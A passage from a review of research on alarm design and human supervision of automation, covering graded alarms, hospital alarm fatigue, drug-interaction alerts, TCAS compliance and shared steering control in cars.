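The same three researchers later tested that possibility by adding such an alarm to the other three systems, and they analyzed data from 59 students. The alarm was designed to stay silent for about seven of the 30 faults, but it was right 69% of the time, and everyone responded to all of its alarms. People using it missed the fewest faults, and the combined performance of person and alarm was also the best. The three-level version came next and was significantly better than the ordinary low-threshold alarm on combined performance, but the two-level version was not. Ten of the 14 people using the three-level version ignored at least 90% of its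 lowest-level alerts.

Much of the benefit of likelihood alarms may come from giving people one set of alarms they believe. Raising the alarm threshold achieves that more simply, which is a serious challenge to likelihood alarms. Designers may still prefer grading because they could be blamed for a fault that fell below the higher threshold. Grading also keeps less certain warnings, such as an amber light, available to anyone with time to use them.

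Neither solution would work as well for rare faults. Almost everyone answered alarms that were right about 70% of the time or more. In the example with faults in 1% of cases, even a red alarm is right only 42% of the time, and the higher-threshold alarm would be no better. Manzey and colleagues found that many people ignored a large share of their alarms even when half were genuine. Bustamante and Bliss's strong alerts were right 88% of the time with similarly rare problems, but only because they simulated a sensor with a d′ of about 4.

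### Experiments in which grading did not help

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from a middle level of alert. They ran two experiments in 2007, each with 12 student pilots who kept a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would pass too close. An ordinary alert signalled a conflict with a red border on the display or the spoken words "conflict conflict". The graded version also had an amber border, or the words "traffic traffic", for cases that were hard to judge.

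In the first experiment, pilots tracked about 7% worse with the graded alert. In the second, graded visual alerts slowed responses to conflicts when tracking was difficult, the same condition in which Sorkin and colleagues had found a benefit. In a dissertation covering four experiments with a similar display, Colcombe also found that graded alerts did not offset the drawbacks of a lower alert threshold.

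These results may be weak evidence about the cry-wolf effect, because there was little of it to reduce. About half of the aircraft were on a conflicting course, and the ordinary alert was right more than 70% of the time. The middle level also reflected how close an aircraft would come, so it partly measured urgency. The pilots could also watch the traffic themselves, so they depended on the alert less than the Berlin students did.

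How a system presents its confidence seems to matter little. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, asked people to judge whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with or without advice from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Across three experiments, the aid gave its judgement with a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, a phrase, or a phrase with a picture. People performed about the same with each format, and far worse than if they had ideally combined their own judgement with the advice.

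*No Effect of Cue Format* found no difference between formats, but this does not show that grading is useless, since all the formats conveyed some degree of confidence. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes a possible reason for the poor results. Earlier research suggests that people move their own threshold in the direction of the aid's advice, but not far enough. Rewording the advice would not necessarily correct that.

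Grading may even do harm when a system is very accurate. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, a recent study of subway security, compared a simple alarm, which labelled bags "danger" or "safe", with a graded alarm that used four levels ("danger", "warning", "possible-safe" and "safe"). With the simple alarm, people got steadily better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones as reliability rose. With the graded alarm, they improved as reliability rose from 70% to 80%, then got worse at 90%. The study recommends graded alarms for less reliable systems and simple alarms for reliable ones, perhaps with automatic switching between them. This recommendation rests on only 18 people, six at each level of reliability, and the fall at 90% could reflect who happened to be in that group.

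### When people keep checking weak alarms

People do not always neglect weak alarms. In the earlier Berlin experiment, half of the 60 participants could click a button to inspect a container before deciding. Of these, those with the ordinary alarm checked 92% of alerts, while those with the graded alarm checked 92% of amber alerts but only 37% of red ones, and acted on the other red ones without checking. The two groups made about equally few wrong decisions. People with graded alarms also completed more orders, whether or not they could check.

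This is the best result for likelihood alarms, because people acted quickly on red alarms and checked amber ones. It agrees with later experiments by Manzey and colleagues, in which access to the underlying data greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect, even when checking took more effort. However, the amount of other work people had affected how they responded.

The check in the Berlin experiment was also unusually easy. A faulty container showed 16 marks and a good one showed 15, so a brief look was enough to tell them apart. The students in Bustamante and Bliss's experiment could also check, but they apparently skipped about three-quarters of weak alerts. Their weak alerts were right only 5% of the time, compared with 29% in Berlin, and they had to turn to another screen to check. When faults are rare, weak alerts are likely to resemble those in Bustamante and Bliss's experiment.

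Scoring complicates the comparison. In the Berlin experiment, participants lost two points for a missed fault and two for a needless repair, so anyone who could not check did best by ignoring amber alerts. Bustamante and Bliss penalised missed faults more heavily, but under their scoring a search was worthwhile only if an alert had more than about a one-in-seven chance of being genuine, and the weak alerts were well below that. So in both experiments, people who neglected weak alarms were mostly doing what the scoring rewarded. Neither experiment shows whether they would also neglect weak alarms when a missed fault could be disastrous and checking all of them was the right policy.

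### When the alarm is silent

Apart from problems with compliance, a disengaged supervisor may also rely too much on an alarm's silence. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey studied this in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, with 65 students and an ordinary alarm on the gauges of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. The alarm caught between 69% and 94% of faults, depending on the group, and a control group had no alarm.

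People whose alarm caught more faults spent less time looking at the gauges. Those with the most reliable alarm noticed about 51% of the faults it missed, compared with 75% for those with the least reliable alarm. This difference was not statistically significant, though it is in the direction that complacency would produce. The most reliable alarm missed one fault every ten minutes, so each person in that group had only three chances to notice one. By the last ten minutes, the groups with alarms did not differ significantly in the share of faults that either the person or the alarm caught.

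Information about likelihood can increase reliance. Du and colleagues had 60 people steer simulated drones and look for threats in photographs, with help from an imperfect detector. They told one group how often the detector's alerts and silences were right (its predictive values), another its overall success rate, and a third how often it detected threats and how often it correctly stayed silent when there was no threat. With the less reliable detector, people who knew the predictive values accepted a silence without checking 84% of the time, compared with 47% and 38% in the other two groups. Compliance with alerts did not differ significantly between the groups.

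The extra reliance seems to have done no harm. Detection was similar in all three groups, and the group that knew only the detection rates tracked worst. Du and colleagues consider 84% nearly ideal because silence was correct 92% of the time. This assumes that probability matching is ideal, but a person who cannot tell one silence from another should check all of them or none, as with alarms.

Adding a red level to an existing alarm does not change what happens below its lowest threshold. In the example with faults in 1% of cases, 5% of faults still produce no alert. People might watch less closely if they trust a graded alarm more, or more closely if it saves them time. Wickens and Colcombe tried to measure this by timing pilots' responses to conflicts that the alert had missed. Compared with the ordinary alert, graded alerts seemed to increase reliance in the first experiment and reduce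 it in the second, where the threshold was lower.

The experiments also gave people far more experience of alarms than most supervisors would get. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk had participants practise on 100 containers, with feedback on every mistake, and then told them how often each colour was right. A fault occurred about every 40 seconds. An operator who sees one genuine alarm a year cannot learn from experience what an amber alert means, and may have only a long run of false alerts to judge by.

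## Graded alarms in hospitals, cockpits and control rooms

In the laboratory, people responded to nearly all strong alerts but neglected many weak ones. Professionals know their work better than student volunteers do, but they also deal with false alarms for years, and a missed alarm can be fatal.

### How many alarms hospital staff face

Alarm fatigue is a loss of sensitivity to alarms that makes staff respond late, badly or not at all. It develops where most alarms need no response. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, a 2025 study, uses the international standard's term "actionable" for an alarm that requires someone to intervene within a set time to prevent or reverse a patient's decline. The study puts the share of actionable alarms in intensive care below 23%. A non-actionable alarm can still be accurate, as when a monitor correctly reports a drop in oxygen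 that ends by itself.

The August 2026 review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reports that 72% to 99% of alarms were non-actionable in older studies and up to 94% in newer syntheses. *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (Stemler, 2018) reports that each monitored patient on children's wards sets off 42 to 155 alarms a day, and that only 0.5% to 1% of alarms warrant action.

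In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) counted 396,011 alarms in two months at three Swedish hospitals. In the two larger departments, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average. More than 85% were technical alarms, which report a fault such as a loose electrode rather than a change in the patient.

The Swedish monitors also grade their clinical alarms. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones, a quarter of which took almost 15 minutes or longer. This resembles the laboratory pattern, but the equipment exaggerates the difference, because staff had to confirm severe alarms at the bedside, whereas milder ones went silent automatically if the patient's readings returned to normal. Confirming an alarm also does not show that anyone examined the patient, and the researchers could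 not tell which alarms were genuine.

Grading alarms does not determine who should respond. No one had the job of watching the central screens, and almost everyone interviewed thought the whole team shared responsibility for alarms. One physician said that colleagues may ignore an alarm because they think it is someone else's problem.

### Ranking drug warnings by severity

Hospital ordering systems warn doctors when two of a patient's drugs may interact. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) analysed 71,350 of these warnings from two American teaching hospitals. Both hospitals used the same checking service, but only one ranked its warnings by severity.

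| Warnings that doctors accepted | Ranked | Unranked |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100% figure is weak evidence that doctors paid attention, because the ranked system's most severe warnings were "hard stops" that blocked the order. Moderately severe warnings are a fairer test, and doctors accepted these more often at the hospital with ranking. That is better than the laboratory results would predict, since ranking tended to reduce responses to weaker alerts in the laboratory. Perhaps doctors read a warning more carefully when they know the system ranks interactions by severity.

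However, the hospitals may have differed in their doctors, patients or ordering software. The large number of warnings does not rule out the effect of such differences, because the comparison involves only two hospitals. Even without ranking, doctors accepted severe warnings more than three times as often as moderate ones, so they could partly distinguish the two by reading the warnings.

A severity label without a hard stop may achieve little. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 warnings that the system classed as very severe. Many of these overrides were probably reasonable, since pharmacists recommended a change in only 3% of those they reviewed. One combination of blood-thinning drugs accounted for half of the warnings. A severity label does not show how likely an interaction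 is to harm a particular patient.

Many other hospital studies compare results before and after a new alert is introduced. This design cannot separate the alert's effect from the effects of anything else that changed, such as new staff, a training campaign or recovery from the unusually bad period that prompted the alert. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 systematic review, found that the studies it covered mostly fell short of its quality criteria. Only 12 of the 56 before-and-after studies allowed for seasonal changes, so favourable results from this design call for caution. The randomised trials had weaknesses too, since only two of the 13 hid upcoming group assignments from the people enrolling participants.

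Tracking an outcome that an alert should not affect helps show whether the alert caused an improvement. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026) did this for outpatients with sinusitis. The system first recorded when its alert would have appeared but did not show it. Once the alert began interrupting doctors, the share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%. Advice on other care, which the alert did not target, rose only from 66% to 71%. A general improvement in care is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in antibiotic treatment, although a separate campaign about antibiotics could have produced the same pattern.

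*Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* describes a Dutch trial that is the strongest test of showing fewer warnings. Doctors in intensive care override about 90% of interaction warnings, and about 84% of those overrides appear appropriate. In the trial, nine units switched in random order to a system that warned only of high-risk interactions. This system resembles the laboratory alarm with a single high threshold, which did better than graded versions. Among 9,887 patients, the rate of high-risk drug combinations fell by 12%. But four of the nine units had no interaction warnings before the trial, so some of the benefit may have come from adding important warnings instead of removing unimportant ones.

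A hospital may be able to reduce the burden of alerts by revising only a few of them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) reports that 11 of one institution's 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

### Delays and AI filters

Many monitor alarms are so brief that a short delay would prevent them from sounding. In a Kenyan neonatal unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* used 150,000 hours of recordings from ordinary wards to estimate the effect of different settings. Lowering the blood oxygen threshold from 88% to 80% would have removed 88% of alarms, and a 15-second delay would have removed 71% of the rest. Together, they would have left about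 3% or 4% of the original alarms. With the lower threshold, however, a patient whose oxygen stayed at 82% would not set off an alarm.

*The Physiological Effects of an Adjusted Alarm Architecture* (2025) tested alarm filters and delays in a neonatal intensive care unit where nurses received alarms on handheld devices. The number of alarms fell by 84%, and critical events did not differ significantly between the 54 patients under the old system and the 47 under the new one. The researchers concluded that patient safety was not at risk, but an increase in rare events could easily go undetected in groups this small. Nurses still reported too many alarms and sometimes missed one. Reducing alarms without visible harm is worthwhile, but the study does not show that detection improved.

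Newer work has the same gap. *Alert burden when monitoring patients’ vital signs continuously at home* (2026) reports that filters cut alerts from a median of 74 to 5 per patient per day, but could not establish whether the remaining alerts still caught patients who were getting worse. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, an October 2026 review, adds that fewer alerts are not enough if staff must compensate by watching patients more closely.

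AI filters are meant to remove false alerts without raising the threshold for everyone. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (2026) followed 445 people with implanted heart monitors. After clinics switched on the filter, the alerts that staff had to review fell by 41%, from 4,261 to 2,509. However, the filter suppressed only 1,007 alerts, or 29% of those that would otherwise have reached staff. The remaining 745 of the 1,752 fewer alerts had other causes, so the before-and-after comparison overstates the filter's effect. The count also does not show whether any of the suppressed alerts were genuine.

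In a simulation using hospital records, *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* (2026) found that a neural network reduced the false-alarm rate by 38% compared with simple thresholds while detecting about 85% of events. However, *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, an October 2026 review, found only limited evidence from prospective use that AI monitoring reduces illness or deaths.

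### A warning before a command in the cockpit

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and issues alerts in two stages. A traffic advisory warns the crew that another aircraft may become a threat. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory commands a manoeuvre, such as climbing, descending or levelling off, and shows the required vertical speed. The *ACAS Safety Letter* (2002) from EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, states that pilots should not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone but should follow a resolution advisory.

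The first stage therefore prompts the crew to look and prepare. As with other staged alarms, a pilot who does not respond to it loses some preparation time but still gets the stronger alert.

According to the *TCAS RA Survey* on SKYbrary, an aviation safety library, estimates of how often pilots failed to follow TCAS commands once ranged from 1% to 35%. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace. Its first method checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed.

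| First command | Number assessed at 8 seconds | Correct after 8 seconds | Correct after 12 seconds, if the command lasted that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 21% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 31% |
| Level off | 759 | 43% | 63% |
| All, including three others | 1,032 | 38% | 55% |

This method is strict at 8 seconds, because a pilot in level flight who takes the expected five seconds to react needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required speed of descent and just misses the deadline. A second method, which allowed for reaction time and normal acceleration, counted 55% of responses as correct after 8 seconds and another 31% as weak, meaning the aircraft was changing its vertical speed in the right direction but not enough. At most 33% of responses to climb and descend commands were correct by either method.

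If the second method is right, few pilots refused outright, and the main problem was slow or hesitant flying. That differs from the cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore an alarm. But the study did not examine why pilots responded as they did. The level-off figures may also overstate compliance, because these commands typically occur when an aircraft is approaching its assigned altitude quickly, and many pilots would have levelled off soon anyway.

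Following commands seems to matter, since aircraft passed each other with more vertical distance when their pilots complied. EUROCONTROL reviewed 90 cases in which aircraft came too close, and two of the seven most serious involved a pilot who did not follow a command. Neither finding shows whether the early warning helps, because no comparison group received commands without it.

The second stage of TCAS can also be off without the crew noticing. In a two-week sample of 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 on which TCAS was set to give only traffic advisories for at least five minutes at higher altitudes. Most were probably selection errors, which are easy to miss because the display still shows surrounding traffic. On another 1,715 flights, TCAS was not working at all.

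Airbus offers two remedies. One prevents some alarms by reducing the number of commands issued in busy airspace. The other helps crews follow the commands, through either the autopilot or the guidance on their displays. This should make the manoeuvre more accurate, but when the autopilot flies it, the pilot supervises and gets less practice at flying it by hand.

### Rationing priorities in control rooms

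In refineries, chemical plants and power stations, software makes it easy to add alarms, and every engineer has a reason to give their own alarms high priority. The American standard ISA-18.2 and the British guidance EEMUA 191 are meant to limit both the number of alarms and the share with high priority. An event should trigger an alarm only if the operator needs to act on it. The alarm's priority should depend on how serious the consequences would be and how much time the operator has to prevent them. As a rough target, 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

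The standard also suggests an average of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator. Over a 12-hour shift, that is about 72 alarms, of which only three or four would be high priority. Nurses in the larger Swedish emergency departments each faced 17 or 18 alarms an hour, about three times the suggested rate.

These targets are rules of thumb from industrial practice. A quota prevents engineers from marking every alarm as urgent, but it cannot ensure that the right alarms receive the highest priority, and meeting it does not prove that operators catch more faults. Averages can also obscure what happens during alarm floods, when priorities matter most. The standard treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood, and a single failure may set off hundreds. If 200 alarms sounded in ten minutes and 5% were high priority, the operator would have ten urgent alarms to deal with before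 looking at any of the others.

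## Simulator and test-track studies of shared control in cars

Advocates of shared control want to keep people involved in a task at all times, so that they don't need an alarm to call them back after a machine has been doing it without them. In cars, researchers have mostly studied haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation both apply force to the same steering wheel or pedal. Some lane-keeping systems on the market already work this way.

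*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) limits the term "shared control" to tasks that either the person or the machine could do alone in the right conditions. That excludes warnings, because the driver still does all the steering, and the computers that stabilise some military aircraft, because no pilot could fly those aircraft unaided. The same car can use shared control for steering, with the wheel guiding the driver, and traded control for speed, with cruise control managing it.

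### Two torques on one wheel

In the simplest design, the guiding torque (twisting force) is proportional to the gap between the car's position and its intended path:

total torque = driver's torque + K × (intended position − present position)

The constant K, called the gain, sets how hard the system pulls for each metre of error. If K is 2 newton metres (Nm) per metre and the car is 0.3 metres left of its path, the wheel pulls to the right with 0.6 Nm. A practical system would measure the error some way ahead of the car, so that the pull begins before the car has strayed.

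Now suppose the intended path runs close to a parked car, and the driver wants to pass a metre further out. On a straight road, the car holds a steady position when the two torques cancel, so the driver must keep pushing against the guidance. These figures, which are only illustrative, show how much the gain matters:

| | Low gain (2 Nm per metre) | High gain (10 Nm per metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Push needed to stay 1 metre from the intended path | 2 Nm | 10 Nm |
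| Distance from the intended path if the driver pushes with 3 Nm | 1.5 metres | 0.3 metres |

At low gain, the driver does most of the steering and can easily correct the machine, but gets little help. At very high gain, the car practically steers itself and the driver becomes a supervisor, even with hands still on the moving wheel.

The formula has two other consequences. When the driver and the machine agree, the gap is close to zero and so is the pull, so the driver may not be able to feel whether the system is on. If the guidance cuts out while the driver is pushing against it, nothing opposes the push and the car swerves.

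### The debate over six pitfalls

De Winter and colleagues debated shared versus traded control in front of their students for about ten years, and their 2022 article presents that debate. Abbink argues for shared control, de Winter argues for traded control, and Petermeijer looks for common ground. They organise the argument around six pitfalls of automation.

| Pitfall | Abbink's case for shared control | De Winter's reply |
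|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the situation or the automation's mode | Drivers continuously feel what the automation intends | The forces can be too weak to feel |
| Loss of skill | Drivers keep steering | Physical guidance can hamper the learning of movements |
| Unbalanced workload | Drivers do not go from idleness to an emergency | Systems on sale need status lights and hands-on warnings, which add work |
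| Behavioural adaptation, such as driving faster because the car seems safer | Designers can anticipate it | It has already appeared in a simulator |
| Misuse, or relying on automation too much | Drivers feel the automation's limits | Serious crashes are rare, and engineers learn from them |
| Disuse, or switching useful automation off | Drivers can correct it without switching it off | Opposing forces annoy drivers |

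Abbink blames these pitfalls on traded control, not on automation itself. Airlines can make traded control work because pilots are selected and trained for it and usually have more time to react, whereas drivers are mostly amateurs and have only seconds to react. Abbink recommends shared control for as long as drivers are responsible for stepping in at any moment, and traded control once a manufacturer can accept responsibility while the automation is on.

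De Winter objects that a system that needs human input also preserves human error. Automation already keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance more precisely than people do, so involving the driver in those tasks reduces accuracy. De Winter also cites automatic emergency braking, a form of traded control that European regulators have made mandatory. Abbink would exclude it from the comparison because it acts only at the last moment, so no driver relies on it for ordinary driving. De Winter thinks this excludes a counterexample by definition. Emergency braking is good evidence that taking control from people can save lives, but Abbink is right that it has little bearing on disengagement, because a system that acts for a second every few years gives drivers little reason to stop watching the road.

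Petermeijer proposes that the choice between shared and traded control should depend on the surroundings. Traded control should work well where the car can give the driver plenty of notice, as on a simple motorway, but where the automation may reach its limits without warning, a driver who is already steering can respond sooner. The proposal is plausible, but the curves that illustrate it are hypothetical. Petermeijer also suggests that after long use of shared control, drivers might keep their hands on the wheel but stop paying attention. This is the most important doubt about shared control as a remedy for disengagement, but there was little evidence either way.

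### Small gains in routine driving

Most experiments have measured how accurately people drive with guidance, and the improvements are modest. De Winter and colleagues cite a 2017 simulator study in which drivers on a narrow road strayed an average of 8.7 centimetres from the lane centre without guidance and 7.4 centimetres with it. In a 2015 study on a wider road, the average fell from 23 centimetres to 14 or 16, depending on the type of guidance.

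Results for a guiding accelerator pedal are less favourable. In one 2008 experiment, the time gap to the car in front varied slightly more with the pedal (a standard deviation of 0.49 to 0.55 seconds) than without it (0.48). De Winter presents another experiment from that year as showing a benefit, but the reported figures are 0.23 with the pedal and 0.20 without, which would be slightly worse unless the two were swapped.

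Drivers may also use up the safety margin that guidance provides by driving faster. In the 2017 study, they averaged 113.3 km/h with steering guidance and 105.7 km/h without it. That 7% increase gives the car about 15% more energy in a crash, while the guidance improved accuracy by only 1.3 centimetres. The speed increase disappeared when the guidance gradually weakened above a set speed. This supports Abbink's view that designers can deal with such adaptation, although de Winter would prefer a system that prevents speeding.

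Abbink replies that accuracy is not the main purpose. In a 2012 experiment, drivers with guidance kept their lane better than unaided drivers or the guidance system alone. With nobody holding the wheel, the system kept the car on the road but steered rather poorly. Guidance that steers poorly on its own may be good for engagement, since a driver who lets go will soon notice the difference. The experiment did not include traded control, so it cannot show whether shared or traded control keeps drivers more attentive.

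### When the guidance stops or is wrong

A sudden loss of guidance is a better test. In a 2008 study by Frank Flemisch and colleagues, the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who shared control with it stayed in their lane, while everyone using full automation left the road. This is the clearest result in favour of shared control in the debate. De Winter does not dispute it but doubts that it matters much, because a complete sensor failure at the worst possible moment is rare. But that is a weak objection, since supervisors are there to handle rare failures.

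In other emergencies, the driver's involvement can be the problem. A 2020 simulator study had automation steer around a pedestrian. It always avoided a collision when it worked as intended and had sole control. With shared control, some drivers still crashed because the system needed them to steer as well. The researchers also tested automation that did nothing and automation that steered into oncoming traffic, and in both cases drivers with shared control were better able to prevent a collision. De Winter used the results to estimate the number of collisions in 1,000 emergencies, assuming the automation steers correctly in 99% of them and into traffic in the rest:

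| Arrangement | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Shared control, strong guidance | 55 |
| Shared control, weak guidance | 228 |

By this estimate, automation alone would still do best if it were right only 75% of the time. The low gain lets drivers easily correct the machine's mistakes but also spoil its correct actions. These figures cover a manoeuvre lasting a few seconds and don't measure whether a driver stays engaged on a long journey.

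A test-track study by Petermeijer and colleagues, published in 2022, compared traded and shared control using the same steering software, which guided the car uncomfortably close to a parked one. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Those with shared control steered further out while the wheel pulled against them. Both could be annoying, but the drivers preferred shared control. If this preference lasts, fewer people may switch the system off, but the preference does not show that drivers watched the road more carefully.

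According to Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, the 2015 study found that continuous steering support had complacency after-effects (changes in driving that persist once the support ends). Support that acted only when the car strayed too far avoided them. This may be because continuous support makes some of the small steering corrections, while support that acts only outside a set band leaves those corrections to the driver.

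There is more research on after-effects of full automation. *Automation Aftereffects*, by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, describes simulator studies in which people drove worse, responded later and swerved harder after a period of automation, especially a long one. This is possibly because steering depends on a close link between where people look and how they move their hands. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* argues that this link breaks down when the car takes over the steering. (Level 2 cars control their own steering and speed while the driver supervises.) The paper cites an experiment in which drivers looked further ahead while the car steered, but were less stable after taking control to avoid an obstacle. Shared control should preserve more of this link, at least at low gain.

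None of these studies tested skill after months of use. De Winter's warning that guidance may erode skill is based on research into how people learn movements, which may not apply to experienced drivers. De Winter also calls it speculative to claim that shared control causes less skill loss than traded control, but the opposite claim is equally speculative.

### Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel

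Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether requiring drivers to hold the wheel would keep them engaged. On a Swedish test track, 106 Volvo Cars employees each supervised a car that steered itself very reliably behind another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved to reveal an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either a full rubbish bag or an inflatable car.

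In the first experiment, 30 people received brief instructions to supervise and no reminders. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only six people steered, but nobody crashed because the car braked by itself.

For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake. A reminder appeared if they looked away too long, and some also received one if they took their hands off the wheel. Sixteen read a short manual about the car's limitations. The other 60 had half an hour of training, which included a video of the car failing to detect an obstacle.

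| Instructions | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Eyes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Car | 5 of 15 |

The reminders got drivers to look at the road more and hold the wheel when told to. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Many had expected the car to deal with it. One driver who hit the bag said, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag". Half an hour of faultless driving had apparently influenced drivers more than the training did. An earlier error by the car did not prevent crashes either. In the group with the manual, the car had drifted into the next lane 15 minutes earlier. Six of the 16 drivers failed to correct it, and five still crashed into the bag.

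Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, examined the same 76 drivers more closely. Among the 60 who had the training, those who had to hold the wheel typically began steering 1.3 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others. Drivers holding the wheel therefore steered later, the opposite of what a remedy should achieve, though the difference was not significant. Both groups showed visible surprise at about the same time, roughly 7.5 seconds before the obstacle.

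The crash figures are less conclusive. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not have to. With groups of this size, the requirement's effect on the crash rate could plausibly be anything from a decrease of 16 percentage points to an increase of almost 30. Pipkorn and colleagues note that holding the wheel might help more when the car steers wrongly, because a driver may resist the movement by reflex. They cite a study of lane drift in which drivers intervened more successfully when the car required them to hold the wheel after they ignored reminders to look at the road.

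Inattention and mistaken expectations probably combined to cause the crashes, although all but one of the drivers watched the road throughout the last two seconds. Among drivers with the training, 38% of those who crashed had glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. In another analysis, 70% of all the drivers who crashed had paid relatively little attention to the road during the preceding half hour. Some may have looked back in time to see the obstacle but too late to work out that the car would not avoid it.

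Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust that the car would handle the obstacle, 21 crashed, while none of the other 30 did. However, the drivers rated their trust afterwards, so those who had done nothing may have reported more trust to explain their inaction. The setting may also have encouraged drivers not to act. Test leaders sat in the car, the obstacles were soft, and some drivers said that hitting one in a controlled test was probably not dangerous. The proportion who crashed is therefore a poor guide to how often drivers would crash on real roads.

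Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver leads and shares control. Their experiments support their account of the problem better than the second remedy, because they did not test shared control. The drivers held a wheel that moved by itself. Shared control with strong guidance could feel very similar to what the drivers who crashed experienced. Weak guidance would require drivers to help steer throughout, which might make it harder for them to believe that the car needs no help.

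### Automation as the backup

Another approach reverses the usual roles, so that the person drives and the automation takes over only when the person is distracted. *Adaptive automation: automatically (dis)engaging automation during visually distracted driving* (Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter, 2018) compared this approach with its opposite in a desktop simulator. Thirty-one people steered at a fixed speed and had to change a CD six times during each drive. An eye tracker triggered the changes of control.

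In the backup condition, the automation began steering after the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds and returned control after they had watched the road for 4.5 seconds. In the forced condition, the car normally steered itself but returned control to drivers who looked away, much as some cars penalise inattention by switching the automation off.

| Median result | Manual driving | Backup | Forced return to manual |
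|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the lane centre | 0.54 metres | 0.33 metres | 0.18 metres |
| The same, counting only manual steering | 0.55 metres | 0.42 metres | 0.71 metres |
| Largest distance from the lane centre | 2.49 metres | 1.67 metres | 3.14 metres |
| Workload as drivers rated it (0 to 100) | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |

The forced condition had the best average only because the car steered itself 76% of the time. It gave people control when they were least prepared for it, and their manual steering was worse than in the other conditions, partly because the physical wheel was not always centred when control returned. People also looked away from the road slightly more than in manual driving, despite the threat of losing the automation.

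Twenty-two of the 31 participants preferred the backup. But they also looked away more with it than in either other condition, apparently because they trusted it to steer. The automation never failed in this experiment, so their trust did them no harm. With imperfect automation, drivers could become complacent about driving the car instead of about supervising the machine.

Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues later tested imperfect automation with 91 students, who did a memory task on a separate screen during drives of less than three minutes. People supervising automation were visually distracted 75% of the time, compared with 54% for those with a backup and 53% for those driving without any automation. Over these short drives, people with the backup were about as attentive as ordinary drivers.

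Drivers with an automated backup hit a stationary obstacle, either a fallen tree or a stalled motorcycle, in 45 of 102 encounters, while those driving without automation avoided every obstacle. In 19 of the collisions, the driver was trying to steer away but could not regain control from the automation. Another 18 resulted from malfunctions, such as the system keeping control although the driver was looking at the road. The researchers reasonably conclude that complacency caused few of the collisions. But a backup that prevents an alert driver from steering is still dangerous, and guidance that the driver could overpower might avoid that problem.

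One version of the backup took over only if the driver was distracted and the car was about to leave the road or hit something. It controlled the car 17% of the time, compared with 56% for the version that responded to distraction alone, and it was less frustrating. However, drivers hit the obstacle in 33 of 50 encounters with the less intrusive version and in 12 of 52 with the other, which suggests that it was less safe. Technical faults and differences in speed may explain some of that gap. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues say that safety was not reduced, because the cars spent a similar amount of time off the road, but given the collisions, the experiment does not show that the less intrusive version was as safe.

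One result of the same experiment seems to contradict Pipkorn's. Ten of the 13 people who supervised the automation with their hands off the wheel did not respond to the first obstacle, compared with two of the 13 who kept a hand on the wheel, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. At the second obstacle, two people in each group did not respond. These students were busy with another task and had supervised the car for only about a minute, whereas the Volvo drivers had spent half an hour learning to trust theirs. A hand on the wheel may help a distracted person start to respond but not correct a driver's belief that the car will act.

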